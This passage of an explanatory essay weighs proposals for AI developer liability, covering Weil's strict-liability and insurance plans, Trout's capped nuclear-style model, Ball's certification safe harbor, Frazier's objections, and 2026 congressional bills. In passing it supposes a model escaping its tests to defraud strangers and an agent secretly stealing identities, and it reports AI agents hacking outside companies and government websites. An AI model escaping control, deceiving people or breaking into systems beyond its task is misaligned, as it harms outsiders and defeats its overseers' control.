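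The forum debate also covered fairness. Abungu and co-authors thought it unfair to make a developer pay regardless of what it had done to prevent harm. They preferred to presume the developer at fault unless it proved otherwise, as the law does with some airline accidents. A practising lawyer replied that any rule will be unfair to someone, and that the victims have done nothing wrong either. The lawyer also doubted that the airline rule would work for ordinary injuries. A plane crash involves enough money to pay for a long dispute about fault, but somebody who loses $50,000 because of an AI system could not afford one. The lawyer thought that without strict liability, developers would in practice not be held liable in such cases.

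They also disagreed about whether strict liability would drive companies abroad. Abungu and co-authors argued that governments competing for AI companies would be reluctant to adopt it, and noted that the British government had worried about giving developers too much responsibility. A commenter answered that courts would presumably apply the law of the place where the harm happened. A Chinese company selling in the US would then face the same liability as an American one, and an American company would gain nothing by moving unless it also gave up its American customers. This is a good answer for companies with customers or property in the US, but Weil is less confident about companies with neither.

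### Capping liability, as with nuclear power

Another way to limit the burden on developers would be to follow the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the owners of nuclear power plants to carry insurance but caps what they can owe after an accident. In his Lawfare reply, Weil took van der Merwe and his co-authors to be suggesting that the Act might be a good model for AI, and he criticized them for it. They had mentioned it only as an example of a legislature changing liability rules.

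Cristian Trout does recommend it as a model. His *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes special rules for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable. Its liability would be strict but capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

One objection to a cap is that it makes companies careless. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company can pay. If the law set the cap well above the company's assets and required insurance, the company would have more at stake than it does now. Trout expects that without a cap, insurance would be too expensive for developers. Trout thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mostly make companies do less, without making them more careful. Trout also sees AI's wider benefits as a reason to keep premiums affordable.

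Trout expects insurers to fund safety research and inspect developers as well as pay claims. They would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks, which would give them a shared interest in this work. In the nuclear industry, insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and companies also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once forced out the heads of a power company by telling the company's board and the federal regulator that those heads had ignored warnings.

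Weil rejects the nuclear model because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Because no rules short of a ban on AI above some level of capability could guarantee safety, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst disasters. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims.

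In Weil's clinical-trial example, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe amounts to $2 billion in expected harm. Under a $200 billion cap, the developer and its insurers would be responsible for $400 million of that, and the other $1.6 billion would cost them nothing. But a developer with $5 billion in assets and no insurance would have only $10 million at stake even with unlimited liability. The cap is therefore a problem mainly if developers don't pay for the remaining risk in some other way. Trout would make them pay through the government insurance fees, and Weil through punitive damages after near misses.

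### What Weil says liability cannot do

Foreign developers are one of the gaps that Weil acknowledged in *The limits of liability* (2024). If one country adopts strong liability rules, AI development may move to countries that do not. A foreign company that hurts Americans could still lose a lawsuit in the US, but the victims might not collect anything if the company had no substantial assets there. A treaty could require countries to enforce each other's judgments, but Weil said in Lawfare that it would need to include the US and China and might not be feasible.

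Liability would also do little to influence governments. The law often protects them from lawsuits, and officials care more about political consequences than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If a government nationalized the leading AI companies, Weil's main tool would be much less effective, though he notes that most regulation would have the same problem. Private companies may also be unable to stop another country's hackers from stealing their models, no matter how much they would owe afterwards. Weil suggests they may need security rules and direct government help.

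Safety research is a public good, because one company's use of a discovery does not leave less for others, and it is hard to stop competitors from copying it. Strict liability gives a company a reason to fund research that reduces its own accidents, but not to consider the benefit to its competitors. Weil would use prizes, subsidies and philanthropy to fund more safety research.

Courts cannot trace some harms to one defendant. Weil does not expect lawsuits to deal with election interference or political disinformation. He also gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out a system that hurts people. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court could plausibly hold it liable, so Weil thinks the government may need to regulate the publication of powerful models directly.

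## Dean Ball, Kevin Frazier and the case for limiting liability

Weil would add other policies where liability falls short, but Dean Ball, a policy writer, thinks liability is a poor way to govern frontier AI developers. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Weil's 2024 paper among the proposals to govern these developers through tort law.

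Ball doesn't oppose all lawsuits over AI. He thinks tort law can handle self-driving cars, robots and most businesses that use AI. He writes that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, few people would dispute that OpenAI should probably be liable. He mainly objects to liability for misuse, in which a customer deliberately uses a model to hurt somebody else. Weil worries more about misalignment, in which the system does something harmful that its user never wanted.

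### Should developers pay for their customers' crimes?

If a fraudster cheats people over the phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if its neglected power line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball expects AI to become a similar platform, with most other technology built on it. In the extreme case, making its developers pay for all misuse would mean charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself."

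The comparison is imperfect because an electricity company can't tell what a customer's computer is doing, while an AI developer can often see what a user is asking for and refuse. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for some tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests. He also thinks it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with an AI system that commits 10,000 frauds a day while its developer has little duty to prevent them.

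Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) contrasts phone companies, which aren't liable for what their customers say, with newspapers, which are liable for what they choose to print. In June 2026 a German court treated Google like a newspaper, ruling that it was liable for its AI search summaries. That case was about false answers, not misuse, but the court did not accept that users should check the answers themselves.

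Ball makes a stronger point when he notes that many platform companies are heavily regulated. Lawmakers shielded them from lawsuits over misuse because they thought statutes and regulation would deal with misuse better. The analogy therefore supports replacing liability with another form of oversight, as Ball proposes, rather than just removing it.

Ball's second argument is about foreseeability. Courts usually limit liability to harms the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Ball argues that because people use intelligence for everything, a developer of human-level AI could foresee almost any harm. He imagines a world where humans think like apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives them full intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for everything people then did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long.

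This is a good objection to strict liability for all misuse, but Weil does not propose that. Under negligence, a developer that foresaw a crime is liable only if the victim can also identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented it. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that one rough test is whether the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a filter would eliminate a 1% chance of $1 billion in fraud losses, an expected saving of $10 million. A developer that skipped it would fail the test if the filter cost $2 million but pass if it cost $50 million, even though the fraud was equally foreseeable.

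Weil would make a developer strictly liable for misuse of a model if releasing it creates risks to outsiders that exceed the benefits the developer can't capture. Otherwise he would apply negligence, making the developer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. He explained that a model may make everybody a little more capable, including criminals, and that removing the danger may be impossible without losing much of the benefit.

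This makes Weil's position on misuse more moderate than Ball's argument implies, but it also loses one of the usual advantages of strict liability, because a court would have to weigh the social benefits of an entire model against its risks. That is harder than deciding whether a developer should have installed a filter.

Ball argues that any liability regime would in practice be strict for developers who publish their models' weights, because a developer that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions. That would follow if courts compared publishing weights with keeping them private, but Weil expects them to ask narrower questions. Still, he finds it plausible that developers who publish weights should always be liable for misuse, depending on how valuable open models turn out to be.

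### Rich defendants and inexpert courts

Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by the Chinese startup Monica AI and built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business's use of Manus injured somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had done little to cause the injury.

Weil would let the companies settle much of this among themselves. Suppose a court awards $10 million and finds Monica 80% responsible and Anthropic 20%. Under joint and several liability, one default rule that Weil suggests, the victim could collect the full $10 million from Anthropic, which could then try to recover $8 million from Monica. The two companies could also agree in their contract to divide the costs differently. Anthropic would bear the risk that Monica couldn't pay, but unlike the victim, it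 can choose whom to supply. This works less well for published weights, because the original developer may have no contract with the people who use them. Weil would then have the court ask which company did the most to create the danger, though he admits that he lacks the technical knowledge to say which it would usually be.

Ball also objects that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first important safety standards. The subjects of those standards would depend on the facts of whichever cases happened to reach court, and one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Weil answered a similar argument in *The case for AI liability*. He wrote that governments' lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because liability leaves companies to choose their own precautions.

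That reply works better for strict liability than for negligence, because under negligence a jury still has to judge the company's choices. But strict liability brings back the problem of the spring. A court therefore can't fully answer both of Ball's objections without giving up on liability for misuse.

Ball's last complaint is that tort law is wasteful. Victims receive only about half the money awarded in tort cases, and lawyers and administrative costs take most of the rest. The federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines pays out about 85% to victims. This is a serious criticism of tort law as a way to compensate people. It matters less to Weil's main purpose, deterrence, because a company that pays $10 million has the same reason to avoid the next accident whether its victim receives $5 million or $8.5 million. But high costs weaken deterrence when they stop victims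 from suing.

### Sharing the risk by contract

Software companies have long avoided most liability, partly because their contracts with users disclaim it. In the second of two February 2025 essays on liability in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball doubted that this protection would last for AI and was not sure that it should. He asked, for example, who should pay if an attacker hijacks an AI agent in a way its user could not have foreseen and a third party loses money.

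He suggested that AI systems could negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover for routine office work but accept much less of the risk for a hospital. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about how their models were trained and how well they performed in tests.

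Weil does not object to companies and their customers settling liability by contract. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) supported giving parties wide freedom to divide or waive liability in their comments on a state report about frontier AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They made an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract with the developer and so had no chance to bargain.

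Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties. But a developer and a florist have little reason to promise a stranger $1 million unless the stranger could otherwise sue for it or the law requires the promise. A commenter on Hyperdimensional similarly argued that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what tort law would give them without a contract. Ball's minimum terms could require compensation for strangers, but then the legislature would decide what developers owe them, and the contract would add little.

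Ball concedes contracts probably don't cover catastrophic risk on their own. He gives the example of a drug company whose research with an AI scientist accidentally starts a pandemic. He doubts liability would help much either, because he thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. For these risks, he would consider technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

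### Certification in exchange for a safe harbor

Ball's April 2025 paper instead proposes that a government commission license several private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which organization would certify them. A certified developer would receive a safe harbor from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models.

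The safe harbor would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (extremely careless). It also would not cover violations of statutes such as consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an internal system that escapes and attacks outsiders. But a certified developer that was merely careless would owe nothing to the victims of misuse.

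This could weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose a certified developer discovers a $1 million fix that would prevent $20 million of fraud. If its certifier doesn't require the fix, and leaving it out isn't grossly negligent, the developer wouldn't be liable for the fraud, so avoiding liability would give it no reason to pay for the fix. Weil and Arnold oppose broad safe harbors for this reason. They note that companies can already present good safety practices as evidence of reasonable care, though the law doesn't treat that evidence as conclusive.

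Weil's main objection is that certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient. Users could avoid products approved by a certifier they didn't trust, but the people those users might hurt could not. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a buyer might prefer a self-driving car that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and that a certifier would have little reason to object.

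Ball anticipated a race to the bottom among certifiers. If the commission found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's license, and every developer that certifier had approved would lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The threat might not be very credible, though, because carrying it out would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

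Weil also questions whether a government could supervise certifiers well. A government that can easily measure safety can enforce a standard directly, as it does when it limits a power station's pollution per unit of electricity. If nobody can measure safety, the government can't tell a good certifier from a bad one. Certification is useful only between these extremes, and Weil sees no strong evidence that AI falls between them.

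Weil suggested a compromise in which certification would protect developers only from claims by users, and uncertified developers would face strict liability. This would leave very little of Ball's safe harbor, because most victims of misuse are not the model's users. Ball's fallback might be easier to agree on. He would consider limiting the safe harbor to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, developers would have either no protection or only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. That would preserve some liability for the disasters Weil cares about most, but would still protect developers from claims over smaller harms, such as a $5 million fraud.

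Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, raised other problems with private certification in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. He argued that a private certifier can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and that developers who expect their models to transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit years later. The second problem also applies to Weil's proposals and is one reason he wants compulsory insurance. Leicht added that certification attracts developers only as long as they fear liability, so its supporters have little reason to make tort law more predictable.

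California considered this idea in SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, a policy organization where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The state's appropriations committee held the bill in 2025. Weil called the bill as introduced "net negative" because it would have stopped third parties from suing.

### When the user meant no harm

The two men are closer on misalignment. The table compares their positions on four cases, assuming that the developer has joined Ball's certification scheme.

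| Case | Ball | Weil |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a model whose developer carelessly left out an ordinary safeguard | Developer owes nothing unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Developer is liable |
| A fraudster gets round every reasonable safeguard | Developer owes nothing | Developer pays only if the model's risks to outsiders exceed its wider benefits |
| A model escapes from its developer's tests and defrauds people | Developer should probably be liable | Developer is strictly liable |
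| A customer asks an AI agent to start a business, and it secretly steals people's identities | Safe harbor doesn't apply, so other law decides | Developer is strictly liable if nobody else could have foreseen it |

Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 for cases like the last one, and he worked on a very similar bill in New York. Both bills leave misuse to existing law.

This was partly a lesson from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of major models to adopt safety measures such as audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Ball treats the bill as an attempt to use negligence law to police misuse. Weil thinks it would hardly have changed liability, because the final version mostly restated the duty of reasonable care that developers already had. But its supporters emphasized misuse, so opponents could easily compare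 the bill to suing a knife maker over a stabbing. Weil expects voters to find it more obvious that a company should pay when its system does something the user never intended.

### Kevin Frazier and the state laws

Kevin Frazier, then a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, criticized the Rhode Island bill in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thought the families of people harmed by chatbots were right to sue, but that it was too early to make tort law a main way to regulate AI while the technology and society's expectations of it were still changing.

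Frazier also worried about the more than 1,000 AI bills then under consideration, most of them in the states. Developers sell the same model nationwide, so each new law would give them another set of vague terms to interpret, such as "unreasonable risk". Large companies could hire more lawyers, but small ones might not be able to. State officials and judges might lack the expertise to enforce the laws consistently, and companies might produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. He wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI and pointed to a House budget bill that would have suspended many state AI laws for ten years.

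Weil replied eight days later. He argued that the basic rules of negligence are already similar across the states, and that strict liability avoids conflicting requirements because it doesn't tell a company what to do. He is right that a developer wouldn't have to build a different model for each state. But states could still disagree about which systems to cover, who should pay and how much, so the developer would have trouble predicting its costs. A small company might find strict liability easier to understand than dozens of safety rules but still be unable to afford it.

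Frazier and Weil also disagreed about how to prove what an AI system "intended". A person commits fraud only if they know that what they say is false, and many people doubt that an AI system knows anything. Under the Rhode Island bill, if a jury would infer that a human who acted the same way had the necessary state of mind, it could presume the same of the AI system unless the developer showed otherwise. Frazier objected that this would make it much easier for plaintiffs to win. Weil included the presumption because victims might otherwise have no claim, even if the system had deceived them in a way that would plainly be fraud if a person did it.

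Weil's strongest argument was that Congress was unlikely to replace the state laws with its own, given its record on technology, so the moratorium would leave AI companies with "no accountability at all." That was an overstatement, because suspending laws about AI would not necessarily stop somebody from bringing an ordinary negligence suit. But the moratorium would probably have blocked bills like Rhode Island's. Weil did not oppose national rules, and thought federal liability legislation could have advantages.

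The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution the next day that a narrower attempt to override state laws might follow.

### Congress in 2026

He was right about that. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar laws "targeting the development of AI models" while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

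By September, senators were considering a similar proposal, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Alina Maria Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft would also override state AI laws. Victims would get no compensation from a duty that only the government can enforce, so whether ordinary lawsuits survived would matter a great deal to Weil's plan.

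Other senators wanted more liability after AI agents hacked into outside companies and government websites. Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a hearing on 30 September, most of his Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, while law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability. By the next day, Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for such hacks, Edward Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

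Hawley summed up his position with "if you break it, you pay for it," as quoted by Yuqing Liu in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). That describes strict liability well, but the plan he announced required recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Ball's safe harbor would not protect a reckless developer either. A developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing under Hawley's standard but would have to pay under Weil's.

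An advocacy group also sued OpenAI that week over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It did not ask for damages, so the case will not test Weil's ideas about what developers should pay.

Liability now has support from some opponents of AI regulation as well as from people who want stricter control. In September, Gary Marcus complained in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026) that some technology libertarians were calling for liability as a reason not to regulate. Weil had hoped that liability would appeal to libertarians and Republicans, but he also wants compulsory insurance and, for some risks, a regulator that can ban a system.

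In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.
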